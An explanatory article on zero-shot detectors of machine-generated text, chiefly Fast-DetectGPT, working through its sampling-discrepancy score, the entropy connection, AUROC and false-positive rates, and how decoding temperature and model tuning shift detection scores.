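# Detecting machine-generated text by comparing a passage with samples drawn from a language model

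## What these detectors compare and the terms needed

Detectors of machine-generated text are programs that score how likely it is that a language model wrote a piece of writing. Teachers use them on homework. In a 2025 national survey, 43% of American public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 used such tools regularly and another 27% had tried them (cited in DeJager, 2026, *84% of students use AI for homework*). Editors use them to weed out machine-written submissions, and *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on writers who say they were falsely accused. *AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes two cases. The detection company Pangram rated Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* 78% AI-generated; Ballard denied using AI, and the publisher Hachette then cancelled the American edition. The American Association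 for Cancer Research checks peer reviews with Pangram's product, and one reviewer admitted to using AI when questioned about an abnormal result. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites research from 2019 in which unaided readers told machine text from human text only slightly better than chance.

Pangram's product is a classifier that its developers trained on large numbers of human and machine texts until it could separate the two. A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's operator adds to the text during generation, so watermarking requires control over the generation process, as *Sem-Detect* (2026) points out. A third kind, the zero-shot detector, needs neither labelled examples nor the operator's help. It runs an ordinary language model over the passage (the text under test) and works from the probabilities the model assigns. Among zero-shot detectors that compare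 a passage with alternatives, the standard example is the method Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fast-DetectGPT*.

### From tokens to the log-probability of a passage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, while words in other languages are often split into more pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

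Their running example is the fragment "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the fragment and repeats.

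A detector uses the same probabilities on text that already exists. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a passage $x$ with tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$,

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

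where $x_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before position $j$. Suppose the fragment continues with "all the". The model gives "all" 0.44 and then, with "all" in place, gives "the" 0.77. In natural logarithms that is −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08 for the pair. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more predictable text. Because every further token pushes the sum down, researchers often divide by $n$ and compare averages per token.

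A forward pass is one run of a model over a text, and it returns the full set of next-token probabilities at every position at once. At each position the model conditions on the tokens that actually precede it in the passage, even if it would have ranked other tokens higher. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same arrangement in training, where the model always receives the true history instead of its own guesses. The output is a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Computing the log-probability of the passage takes one entry from each row. The same run also produces the other entries, which hold the probabilities of all the tokens the writer did not use, without extra computation. Fast-DetectGPT depends on these other entries.

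### Why a high log-probability proves little

The simplest detector, the likelihood test, computes a passage's average log-probability per token and flags the passage if the average is high. Machine text tends to consist of more probable tokens than human text does, but the subject of a passage also affects its log-probability, and can affect it more than whether a human or a machine wrote it.

A person writes "The sun rises in the east and sets in the west." A machine, prompted for a strange story, writes "The beekeeper salted her hives against the moon." The first sentence is far more predictable to almost any language model because thousands of people have written nearly the same thing, so the likelihood test ranks the person's sentence as more machine-like. Invented but plausible figures illustrate this problem and how to solve it.

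| Sentence | Writer | Average log-probability per token | Same average for alternatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun rises in the east and sets in the west. | person | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| The beekeeper salted her hives against the moon. | machine | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

Early commercial detectors relied partly on perplexity, a form of average log-probability in which low values mean predictable text. According to 张, these detectors easily misjudged scholars with a careful, regular style and people writing in English as a second language, and some universities stopped or restricted their use for a time.

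What the raw score lacks is a measure of how predictable each position was to begin with. Entropy supplies one. Call the negative log-probability of a token its surprise. The entropy at a position is the average surprise over all the tokens that could stand there, each weighted by its own probability:

$$H_j = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p(v \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is the surprise to expect at that position if the next token really came from the model. After "So long and thanks for", the surprise of "all" is 0.82 and that of "that" is 2.53; the weighted average of all four words is 1.21. A writer who continues with "all" has chosen a token 0.39 less surprising than the average, and a writer who continues with "that" has chosen one 1.31 more surprising. Once "all" is in place the probabilities bunch up on "the", and the entropy at the next position falls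 to 0.71. Stock phrases and familiar facts have low entropy throughout, while a story about salted beehives has a good deal more.

The remedy is to compare the passage with alternative versions of itself. The detector draws tokens that the model might have put at each position, scores these alternatives (the contrast samples) the same way as the original, and measures how far the original's score is from theirs. A predictable subject raises the scores of both the passage and its alternatives, so most of its effect cancels. In the table, the sentence about the sun scores slightly below its alternatives and the one about the beekeeper scores clearly above, which puts the two in the right order. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) reduces the procedure to three steps: resample the text, compute the discrepancy between the original and the resampled versions, and decide on that basis. When one model both draws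 and scores the alternatives, and every draw keeps the original context, their average log-probability is the negative sum of the entropies at each position, so the detector is in effect comparing likelihood with entropy.

### The models involved and the access they require

Detection can involve up to three models. The source model is the one that wrote the passage, if a machine did. The sampling model generates the contrast samples, and the scoring model assigns log-probabilities to the passage and to the samples. The same model may fill all three roles.

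In the white-box setting, the detector has access to the source model's probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues need only a service that returns the log-probability of a submitted text, not the model's parameters or architecture. When they wrote in January 2023, such a service existed for GPT-3 but not for ChatGPT.

In the black-box setting, the source model is closed or unknown, so the person running the detector must use a surrogate model instead. For example, to detect text from GPT-4, Bao and colleagues drew samples from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and scored them with the smaller GPT-Neo 2.7B. They justify the substitution by assuming that language models come to share certain features because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. This assumption holds better for some pairs of models than for others.

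A white-box test checks whether one particular model wrote the passage. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* that a teacher or an editor usually wants to know whether any model wrote it. The teacher or editor also has no way of knowing which model to suspect, so the black-box results are the relevant ones for a text of unknown origin.

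### AUROC and the false positive rate

Researchers mostly report a detector's accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human text. If two machine texts score 3.1 and 1.2 and two human texts score 1.5 and 0.4, the machine text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

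Bao and colleagues used this measure to evaluate the likelihood test in the white-box setting, on news, Wikipedia and story passages from five models released between 2019 and 2022, the largest with 20 billion parameters. The test averaged 0.87, against 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT. It scored 0.95 on stories but 0.83 on news and on Wikipedia text, and it fell from 0.91 on the output of GPT-2 to 0.79 on that of GPT-NeoX, the largest model. On Wikipedia-style passages from Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, it scored 0.50, which is no better than chance, while Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.88. Entropy is useful as a reference for comparison, but on its own it also averaged 0.50 across the five models, which makes it close to worthless as a detector.

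These tests, if anything, favoured the likelihood method. For most passages, the researchers had each model continue the first 30 tokens of a human text, so the human and machine passages covered the same subjects. The essays a teacher collects aren't matched in this way. However, the likelihood test did well on ChatGPT text, scoring 0.94 with a surrogate model, just behind Fast-DetectGPT's 0.96 and well ahead of DetectGPT's 0.82. Bao and colleagues speculate that training a model to follow instructions and please human raters pushes it towards high-probability tokens, which would make its text easy to detect by likelihood alone.

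AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well a detector works at the one a school or publisher actually sets. The key figure at that threshold is the false positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags as machine-written. Statisticians call such a mistake a type-I error. At a rate of 1%, a school that checks 2,000 essays its students wrote themselves can expect the detector to flag 20 of them. Reported rates vary widely with the tool and the writers. DeJager cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers at an average rate of 61.3%, while the developer's own technical report on Pangram 4, according to 张, gives a rate of 0.0041% for English text.

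### How the methods followed one another

By 2019 researchers were classifying texts by whether their average log-probability passed a threshold, and this likelihood test was still the most common zero-shot method when DetectGPT appeared in January 2023. DetectGPT uses a second model to make about a hundred light rewrites of the passage, then checks whether the original has a higher log-probability than the rewrites. In October 2023 Fast-DetectGPT replaced the rewrites with tokens drawn at each position from a model's next-token probabilities, eliminating the hundred separate scoring runs. Later detectors kept that sampling step but changed the quantity they compute on each sample. Lastde++, from Xu, Wang and colleagues' *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024), adds a measure of how the token probabilities fluctuate along the passage. SpecDetect++,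 from *SpecDetect* (2025), treats those probabilities as a signal and measures its energy across frequencies. *C-HAT-Bench* (September 2026), a test of detectors on Chinese text, describes all three sampling methods among its detectors. *FIBER* (November 2026), a system that combines evidence from several detectors, still uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its primary text-level signal.

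## Drawing the alternatives and computing the score

Fast-DetectGPT takes four inputs: a passage, a sampling model, a scoring model and a threshold. Bao and colleagues write $q_\varphi$ for the sampling model, $p_\theta$ for the scoring model and $\epsilon$ for the threshold; the Greek subscripts stand for the parameters of the two networks. The method depends on one definition, which settles what probability an alternative version of the passage gets. If $x$ is the passage and $\tilde{x}$ is an alternative with the same number of tokens, then

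$$p_\theta(\tilde{x} \mid x) = \prod_{j} p_\theta(\tilde{x}_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is the alternative's token at position $j$. The context $x_{<j}$ has no tilde because it comes from the original passage. Each alternative token's probability is therefore conditioned on the original tokens before position $j$, not on the alternative's earlier tokens. If the alternative is identical to the passage, the product is the passage's ordinary probability, so $p_\theta(x \mid x) = p_\theta(x)$.

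The score is the sampling discrepancy computed with this function:

$$\mathbf{d}(x, p_\theta, q_\varphi) = \frac{\log p_\theta(x \mid x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}},$$

where

$$\tilde{\mu} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim q_\varphi(\tilde{x} \mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(\tilde{x} \mid x)\right], \qquad \tilde{\sigma}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim q_\varphi(\tilde{x} \mid x)}\left[\left(\log p_\theta(\tilde{x} \mid x) - \tilde{\mu}\right)^2\right].$$

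The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over alternatives, each weighted by the probability that the sampling model would draw it. $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities. A score of 2 means that the passage's log-probability is two standard deviations above that mean. The name conditional probability curvature comes from picturing the passage at a local peak, surrounded by less probable alternatives, though the computation involves no derivatives.

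DetectGPT's formula has the same form. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formulas, which differ only in the average they subtract from the passage's log-probability and the spread they divide by. DetectGPT calculates this average and spread from rewrites of the passage, computing the probability of each rewrite as a separate text.

### The algorithm on a three-word language

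Bao and colleagues' Algorithm 1 estimates the two averages from a finite number of draws, $N$, which they set to 10,000 by default. With $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th contrast sample, the steps are:

1. Run the sampling model over the passage and draw $\tilde{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{x}^{(N)}$ from $q_\varphi(\tilde{x} \mid x)$.
2. Run the scoring model over the passage, find the log-probability of every sample, and average: $\tilde{\mu} \leftarrow \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}^{(i)} \mid x)$.
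3. Estimate the variance: $\tilde{\sigma}^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_i \left(\log p_\theta(\tilde{x}^{(i)} \mid x) - \tilde{\mu}\right)^2$.
4. Compute the score: $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_x \leftarrow \left(\log p_\theta(x) - \tilde{\mu}\right) / \tilde{\sigma}$.
5. Report "probably machine-generated" if $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_x > \epsilon$, and "probably human-written" otherwise.

Step 3 divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$, the usual correction when spread is measured around a mean estimated from the same samples. With 10,000 samples, the correction makes no practical difference.

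A language small enough to work by hand shows what the steps do. Its whole vocabulary is "red", "green" and "blue", the passages are three tokens long, and one model does both the sampling and the scoring. The model gives these probabilities, with natural logarithms in brackets:

| Position | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 (−0.357) | 0.20 (−1.609) | 0.10 (−2.303) |
| 2 | 0.50 (−0.693) | 0.30 (−1.204) | 0.20 (−1.609) |
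| 3 | 0.90 (−0.105) | 0.05 (−2.996) | 0.05 (−2.996) |

The two passages to score are "red red red" and "green green red". A real model would produce different rows for them from position 2 on, because their contexts differ. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the same rows for both.

The three entries for "red red red" sum to a log-probability of −1.16, and those for "green green red" sum to −2.92. Suppose five draws give the contrast samples "red red red" (−1.16), "red green red" (−1.67), "green red red" (−2.41), "red blue red" (−2.07) and "red red green" (−4.05). Their mean is −2.27 and their standard deviation is 1.10, so the passage "red red red" scores about 1.0 and "green green red" about −0.6. Another five draws would give slightly different figures.

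### The line of code that draws the samples

Bao and colleagues draw all 10,000 samples with a single line in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for neural networks:

```python
samples = torch.distributions.categorical.Categorical(logits=lprobs).sample([10000])
```

The variable `lprobs` holds the table of log-probabilities from the sampling model's forward pass, a full-sized version of the colour table. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributions.categorical* shows that `Categorical` treats each row as a separate distribution and rescales it so that its probabilities sum to 1. This changes nothing here because the rows are already log-probabilities. `sample` then draws 10,000 tokens from each row with replacement, so a likely token can come up thousands of times.

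Sampling returns a grid of integers with 10,000 rows and one column for each token in the passage. Each integer is a token's index in the vocabulary, and each row is one contrast sample. Because no draw depends on any other, the code doesn't have the left-to-right loop that ordinary text generation needs.

Drawing with replacement also allows a contrast sample to be identical to the passage. In the colour language, the chance of drawing "red red red" is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.315, so nearly a third of the samples would be exact copies of that passage. For a passage of a few hundred tokens, an exact copy is very unlikely, although many individual tokens will match.

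### Why the samples do not read as text

Independent token sampling can produce incoherent text. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Fast-DetectGPT, gives the example of a passage that opens with "President", where the model assigns the next token a probability of 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". Suppose the original passage reads "President Joe Biden". The third token of every contrast sample is then drawn with "President Joe" as its context, and almost any model would choose "Biden". A sample that has drawn "Donald" as its second token will therefore most likely read "President Donald Biden", and one that has drawn "Biden" will most likely read "President Biden Biden". After a few hundred tokens, the sample is a jumble of words that would each have suited the original text but often clash with their neighbours.

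Drawing tokens independently would be a serious fault in a program that writes text, because the distribution for a later token would contain no information about the tokens drawn just before it. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025), a paper on speeding up generation by predicting several tokens at once, gives a formal account of this problem, which limits how many tokens a program can draw in parallel, even with a model of unlimited capacity. The paper's remedy is to add auxiliary variables that coordinate the choices.

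Fast-DetectGPT needs no such remedy because it uses its samples only to find the log-probabilities that the model's own choices would have had at each position, and the original context is the right one for that. If the detector instead scored "President Donald Biden" as a standalone text, "Biden" would get a very low probability after "President Donald". Nearly every contrast sample would contain many such mismatches, so any coherent passage would score higher than its alternatives, whether a person or a model wrote it.

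A remaining drawback is that the samples never include a different sentence or a different turn in the story, because each alternative token is drawn to follow the original text before it. In the machine's line about the beekeeper who salted her hives, every alternative after "salted" has to follow text that includes "The beekeeper salted". The score reflects how surprising "salted" was at its own position, but not that a model writing freely would probably have written about honey. DNA-GPT, another detector from 2023, does obtain different sentences. As *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes, it cuts the passage off partway and has the model write new continuations. These are readable, but the model has to generate each one token by token.

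### How one forward pass serves every sample

The shared context is also why the method is fast. When DetectGPT rewrites a passage, it changes only about 15% of the tokens, but each change alters the context of every later token. If the fifth token is new, the probabilities from the sixth position onward are out of date, and the scoring model has to run again.

Fast-DetectGPT uses the same context $x_{<j}$ at position $j$ for the passage and every contrast sample, so the table from one forward pass covers them all. To score a sample, it looks up one entry in each row of the table and adds the entries. Scoring 10,000 samples of a 200-token passage takes two million lookups and additions, but no further forward passes.

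If the sampling and scoring models are different, each makes one forward pass over the passage; if one model does both jobs, a single pass is enough. The sampling model's table determines how often each token is drawn, and the scoring model's table determines the token's score. The two models must split text into the same tokens, since the program uses an index drawn from the sampling table to look up an entry in the scoring table.

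### The exact mean and variance

Once the full table is available, the drawing of samples turns out to be unnecessary. Bao and colleagues derive both averages exactly in an appendix. Write $q_j(v)$ for the probability the sampling model gives token $v$ at position $j$, and $\ell_j(v)$ for the scoring model's log-probability of the same token in the same place. Both depend only on the original context. The log-probability of a contrast sample is then the sum of $\ell_j(\tilde{x}_j)$ over all positions, and its average is

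$$\tilde{\mu} = \sum_{\tilde{x}} \left[\prod_k q_k(\tilde{x}_k)\right] \sum_j \ell_j(\tilde{x}_j).$$

The outer sum runs over every possible sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a passage of 200 tokens, the number of such sequences has 940 digits. But consider the term for a single position $j$. It contains $\ell_j(\tilde{x}_j)$, which depends on the token at that position alone. Summing over the tokens at any other position $k$ gives $\sum_v q_k(v)$, and this equals 1 because the probabilities in a row sum to 1. All the other positions therefore drop out, leaving

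$$\tilde{\mu} = \sum_j \tilde{\mu}_j, \qquad \tilde{\mu}_j = \sum_v q_j(v)\, \ell_j(v).$$

The sum has one term for each entry in the table, or ten million terms for the same passage, which a computer can add very quickly.

The variance works out in a similar way. The deviation of a sample's log-probability from $\tilde{\mu}$ is the sum of the deviations at each position, $\ell_j(\tilde{x}_j) - \tilde{\mu}_j$. Squaring that sum produces a squared term for every position and a cross term for every pair of different positions:

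$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 = \sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ell_j(\tilde{x}_j) - \tilde{\mu}_j\right)^2\right] + \sum_{j \neq k} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ell_j(\tilde{x}_j) - \tilde{\mu}_j\right)\left(\ell_k(\tilde{x}_k) - \tilde{\mu}_k\right)\right].$$

Because the draws at $j$ and $k$ are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Each of those averages is zero, since a quantity deviates from its own mean by zero on average. The cross terms vanish, and the rest simplifies to

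$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 = \sum_j \tilde{\sigma}_j^2, \qquad \tilde{\sigma}_j^2 = \sum_v q_j(v)\, \ell_j(v)^2 - \tilde{\mu}_j^2.$$

The exact formula is possible because each draw is independent of the draws before it, which also makes the samples unreadable. If the draws had depended on earlier ones, the cross terms would have remained and the rows would have changed from sample to sample. In Bao and colleagues' tests, the formula and the 10,000 draws gave almost identical accuracy.

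The colour language has 27 possible sequences, but only nine table entries to add up. At position 1, the mean log-probability is 0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.2 × (−1.609) + 0.1 × (−2.303), or −0.802. The means in the other rows are calculated the same way. The last two columns give each passage's log-probability at that position minus the mean.

| Position | Mean $\tilde{\mu}_j$ | Variance $\tilde{\sigma}_j^2$ | "red red red" | "green green red" |
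|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.802 | 0.494 | +0.445 | −0.808 |
| 2 | −1.030 | 0.133 | +0.337 | −0.174 |
| 3 | −0.394 | 0.752 | +0.289 | +0.289 |
| Sum | −2.226 | 1.379 | +1.071 | −0.693 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 1.379, or 1.17. So "red red red" scores 1.071 / 1.17 = 0.91, and "green green red" scores −0.693 / 1.17 = −0.59. The scores from the five draws were 1.0 and −0.6.

The score depends on how each word compares with the alternatives at its position. "Green" is the model's second choice at positions 1 and 2, but it lowers the numerator by 0.808 at position 1 and only 0.174 at position 2, where the probabilities are more evenly spread. At position 3, the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9, yet that position supplies more than half of the total variance, because the one draw in ten that isn't "red" has a log-probability of −2.996. If the model had given "red" a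 probability of exactly 1, the position would have added nothing to either the numerator or the variance.

The exact formula needs the whole row, including thousands of unlikely tokens, but commercial services that reveal probabilities usually return only the highest few. In the "President" example, the three named tokens account for 0.72 of the probability and contribute −0.95 to the mean at that position. If the remaining 0.28 were spread evenly over 100 other tokens, they would contribute another −1.65, and if it were spread over 1,000, they would contribute −2.29. The missing tokens can therefore contribute more to the mean than the named ones. *Glimpse* estimates the missing probabilities from the ones the service returns, for example by assuming that they shrink by a constant factor from each rank to the next. When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, there is no need to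 work out which tokens these probabilities belong to, because the mean and variance depend only on the list of probabilities in each row.

### Log-likelihood plus entropy

With a single model, $q_j(v)$ and $p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j})$ are the same number, and the mean at each position becomes

$$\tilde{\mu}_j = \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j}) = -H_j,$$

which is the entropy at that position with its sign reversed. Subtracting a negative quantity means adding a positive one, so the numerator of the score is

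$$\log p_\theta(x) - \tilde{\mu} = \sum_j \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \sum_j H_j.$$

In terms of surprise, it is the expected total surprise under the model at these positions minus the total surprise of the passage. For the colour table, the expected surprise, or total entropy, is 2.23. The surprise of "red red red" is 1.16, which is 1.07 less than expected, and the surprise of "green green red" is 2.92, which is 0.69 more.

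Bao and colleagues write that they did not expect the plain sum of these two long-established measures to do so well. Entropy alone was no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT closed about 75% of the gap between DetectGPT's AUROC and a perfect 1.0. They attribute 65 of those percentage points to the numerator and 10 to the division by the standard deviation.

Their measurements on news articles written by ChatGPT help to explain why adding entropy, which is useless as a detector by itself, can improve log-probability, which is a decent one. The average standard deviation across single tokens was 2.19 for log-probability and 1.61 for entropy. If the two had been unrelated, their sum would have had a standard deviation of about 2.7, but it was 1.63. Tokens with a low log-probability tend to occur where entropy is high, so adding the entropy cancels much of the variation that comes from the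 context.

When the sampling and scoring models differ, the quantity $-\tilde{\mu}_j$ is no longer an entropy. It is a cross-entropy: the average surprise that the scoring model assigns to tokens drawn from the sampling model. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, write the numerator as

$$L \cdot \left(H(p_1, p_2; s) - I_{p_2}(s)\right),$$

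where $s$ is the passage, $L$ its length in tokens, $p_1$ the sampling model and $p_2$ the scoring model. $H(p_1, p_2; s)$ is the cross-entropy per token and $I_{p_2}(s)$ is the passage's average surprise under the scoring model. They then split the cross-entropy into the sampling model's own entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise that arises because the two models disagree:

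$$H(p_1, p_2; s) = H(p_1; s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1, p_2; s).$$

Suppose the sampling model gives the colours 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some position, while the scoring model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sampling model's entropy is 0.80 and the divergence, which is never negative, is 0.09, so the cross-entropy is 0.89. Replacing the sampling model can therefore raise or lower the score of every passage, whether written by a human or a machine. A threshold chosen for one pair of models does not carry over to another.

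Binoculars, a 2024 detector that also uses a pair of models, combines the same two quantities, surprise and expected surprise. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compares the two formulas. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts one quantity from the other and normalizes the result, while Binoculars divides surprise by expected surprise. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the passage. For the colour passages, the ratio is 0.52 for "red red red" and 1.31 for "green green red". Both formulas put these two passages in the same order, but they can rank some passages differently in a large set of real text.

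### What the standard deviation contributes

Bao and colleagues found that dividing by $\tilde{\sigma}$ raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC by only 0.002, compared with 0.017 for DetectGPT. They kept the division partly because, without it, the scores spread widely for some models and datasets and narrowly for others, which makes them hard to compare.

Wang and colleagues removed the denominator in tests on seven datasets of text from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. When the model had continued a human opening, the average AUROC was 0.715 with the denominator and 0.722 without it. When the model had followed an instruction, the average was 0.515 either way. The result for instructed text is weak evidence about the denominator, because the score barely separated human from machine text even with it. The comparison on continuations is more informative, but Wang and colleagues had trimmed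 each human text and its machine counterpart to the same number of tokens, and in several of the datasets every passage was 200 tokens long.

A passage's length affects the numerator and the denominator of its score differently. Repeating the colour table ten times makes a passage of 30 tokens. The numerator for an all-red passage then grows tenfold, from 1.07 to 10.7. The variance also grows tenfold, so the denominator, which is the standard deviation, grows only by the square root of ten, from 1.17 to 3.71. The score rises from 0.91 to 2.88, although the writer still always takes the most probable word. The score for "green green red", repeated in the same way, falls from −0.59 to −1.87.

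Dividing by the standard deviation removes part of the effect of length. If a passage's tokens are on average exactly as surprising as tokens drawn from the model, chance deviations in the numerator tend to grow with length, but the denominator grows at about the same rate, so the score stays on roughly the same scale. If every token adds a steady surplus, the score grows with the square root of the length. With a threshold of 2, an all-red passage would be classified as human at 12 tokens, where it scores 1.82, and as machine-written at 15, where it scores 2.04. A fixed threshold therefore requires a larger surplus per token in a short passage than in a long one.

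## Why machine text scores above its alternatives, and when it should not

Fast-DetectGPT is based on the hypothesis that language models favour words that are statistically likely in context, while individual people do not. Bao and colleagues reason that a model reproduces the collective habits of the many people whose writing it learned from, whereas a person writes to express a meaning or an intention. Their measurements on news articles seem to support this, with machine-written passages typically scoring around 3 and human ones close to 0.

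The word "curvature" can be confusing because the two DetectGPT papers use opposite signs for the same peak. Mitchell and colleagues place machine text where the log-probability has negative curvature, as in calculus, where the second derivative at the top of a hill is negative. Bao and colleagues call the curvature positive, meaning only that the passage's log-probability is higher than the average of its alternatives. Both programs subtract the alternatives' average log-probability from the passage's and flag high scores.

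### Unaltered sampling gives an average of zero

Suppose a model writes a passage by drawing each token from its own next-token probabilities, with no adjustment, and the same model then does the sampling and the scoring. At every position, the passage's token and the alternative tokens come from the same distribution in the same context. The passage's expected lead over its alternatives at position $j$ is therefore

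$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) - \tilde{\mu}_j \,\middle|\, x_{<j}\right] = \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j}) - \tilde{\mu}_j = 0,$$

because the sum is the definition of $\tilde{\mu}_j$. The result holds in every context, so it also holds on average over contexts, and adding up the positions gives the numerator of the score. Its mean is exactly zero for any model and any length of passage.

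Position 1 of the colour table shows how this happens. "Red" has a probability of 0.7 and lies 0.445 above the mean. "Green" has a probability of 0.2 and lies 0.808 below it, and "blue" has a probability of 0.1 and lies 1.501 below it. Weighted by probability, these deviations sum to zero (0.312 − 0.162 − 0.150). The model picks "red" most of the time, but its less likely picks fall far enough below the mean to offset "red" on average.

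Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger result for AdaDetectGPT, a detector that first learns a transformation of the log-probabilities. As the passage gets longer, the whole score, including its denominator, approaches a standard normal distribution, provided that the variance stabilizes. They checked this on text from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 2.7B with two normality tests on three datasets, and found a clear departure from normality in only one of the twelve comparisons. Their score uses the transformed values, but the argument for a zero mean works for any function of a token's log-probability.

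In a standard normal distribution, only about one value in 740 exceeds 3. If machine passages typically score 3 under the model that wrote them, the model did not sample its words from its unaltered probabilities.

The human average of about zero has an explanation of its own, which doesn't depend on people choosing words by meaning. Training adjusts a model to raise the log-probability of human text. One adjustment open to the network is to multiply all its logits by a common factor $\beta$, which makes every prediction sharper or flatter. After scaling, the log-probability of a token is

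$$\log p_\beta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) = \beta \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) - \log \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j})^\beta.$$

The derivative of this at $\beta = 1$ is $\log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) - \tilde{\mu}_j$, the same term that appears in the numerator. If a model fits its training text well, rescaling can't improve the fit, so the derivative averages zero over that text. Human writing that resembles the training data should therefore score near zero on average, although a particular writer or genre may not, and later tuning of the model can shift that average away from zero.

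Together, the two results count against the hypothesis as a general statement about language models. Text sampled from a well-fitted model's unaltered probabilities has the same average numerator as the human text the model learned from.

### What lifts the score above zero

At any position, a writer can be described by the probabilities $r_j$ of the words that might come next from that writer. This works for a person as well as for a program. If one model does the sampling and scoring, with probabilities $p_j$, the writer's expected lead over the alternatives is

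$$H(p_j) - H(r_j) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r_j, p_j).$$

The first two terms are the entropies of the scoring model and of the writer, and the third is the extra surprise from their disagreement. A writer scores above zero when its text is more predictable than the scoring model expects, by a margin larger than that extra surprise. This can result from how the program draws its tokens, from tuning after the model's initial training, or from a difference between the source model and the scoring model.

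Programs that generate text commonly use decoding settings to alter the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a value below 1 favours the likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

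At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities of the three colours at position 1 change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. The entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.677, and subtracting the divergence of 0.013 from that fall leaves a lead of 0.112. The lead over all three positions is 0.285. Repeating the table 67 times gives a passage of 201 tokens with an average score of 2.0. Keeping only the two most probable colours at each position, with the tie at position 3 broken at random, gives an average of 3.1. In both cases, the preference for common words comes entirely from the sampling program, not from the model's training.

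For temperatures close to 1, a short formula predicts the effect. The average log-probability of the drawn token changes with $1/T$ at a rate equal to the variance $\tilde{\sigma}_j^2$, so the numerator is roughly $(1/T - 1)\,\tilde{\sigma}^2$ and the average score is roughly

$$\left(\frac{1}{T} - 1\right)\tilde{\sigma}.$$

For the 201 colours this gives 2.4, which is above the exact value of 2.0 because the variance shrinks as the probabilities sharpen. Since $\tilde{\sigma}$ grows with the square root of the length, even a small change in temperature becomes detectable in a long enough passage. A setting that flattens the probabilities instead pushes the average below zero.

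Bao and colleagues suspect that tuning makes ChatGPT's text more predictable. With the same two surrogate models, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.870 on text from the untuned GPT-3 and 0.962 on text from ChatGPT. But they had GPT-3 continue an opening, whereas they told ChatGPT to act as a news, fiction or technical writer and set its temperature to 0.8. They chose 0.8 to encourage unpredictable and varied writing, although any temperature below 1 makes the output more predictable than sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities would. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of tuning from the effects of the prompt and temperature.

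Tuning also can't raise the average score when the tuned model scores its own unaltered output, because that average is zero for every model. Tuning helps detection only if the scoring model still spreads its probability over the wider range of words that an untuned model would use. A mismatch between the source and scoring models can also hurt detection, because text from a source model that is as varied as the scoring model but tends to use different words will score below zero on average.

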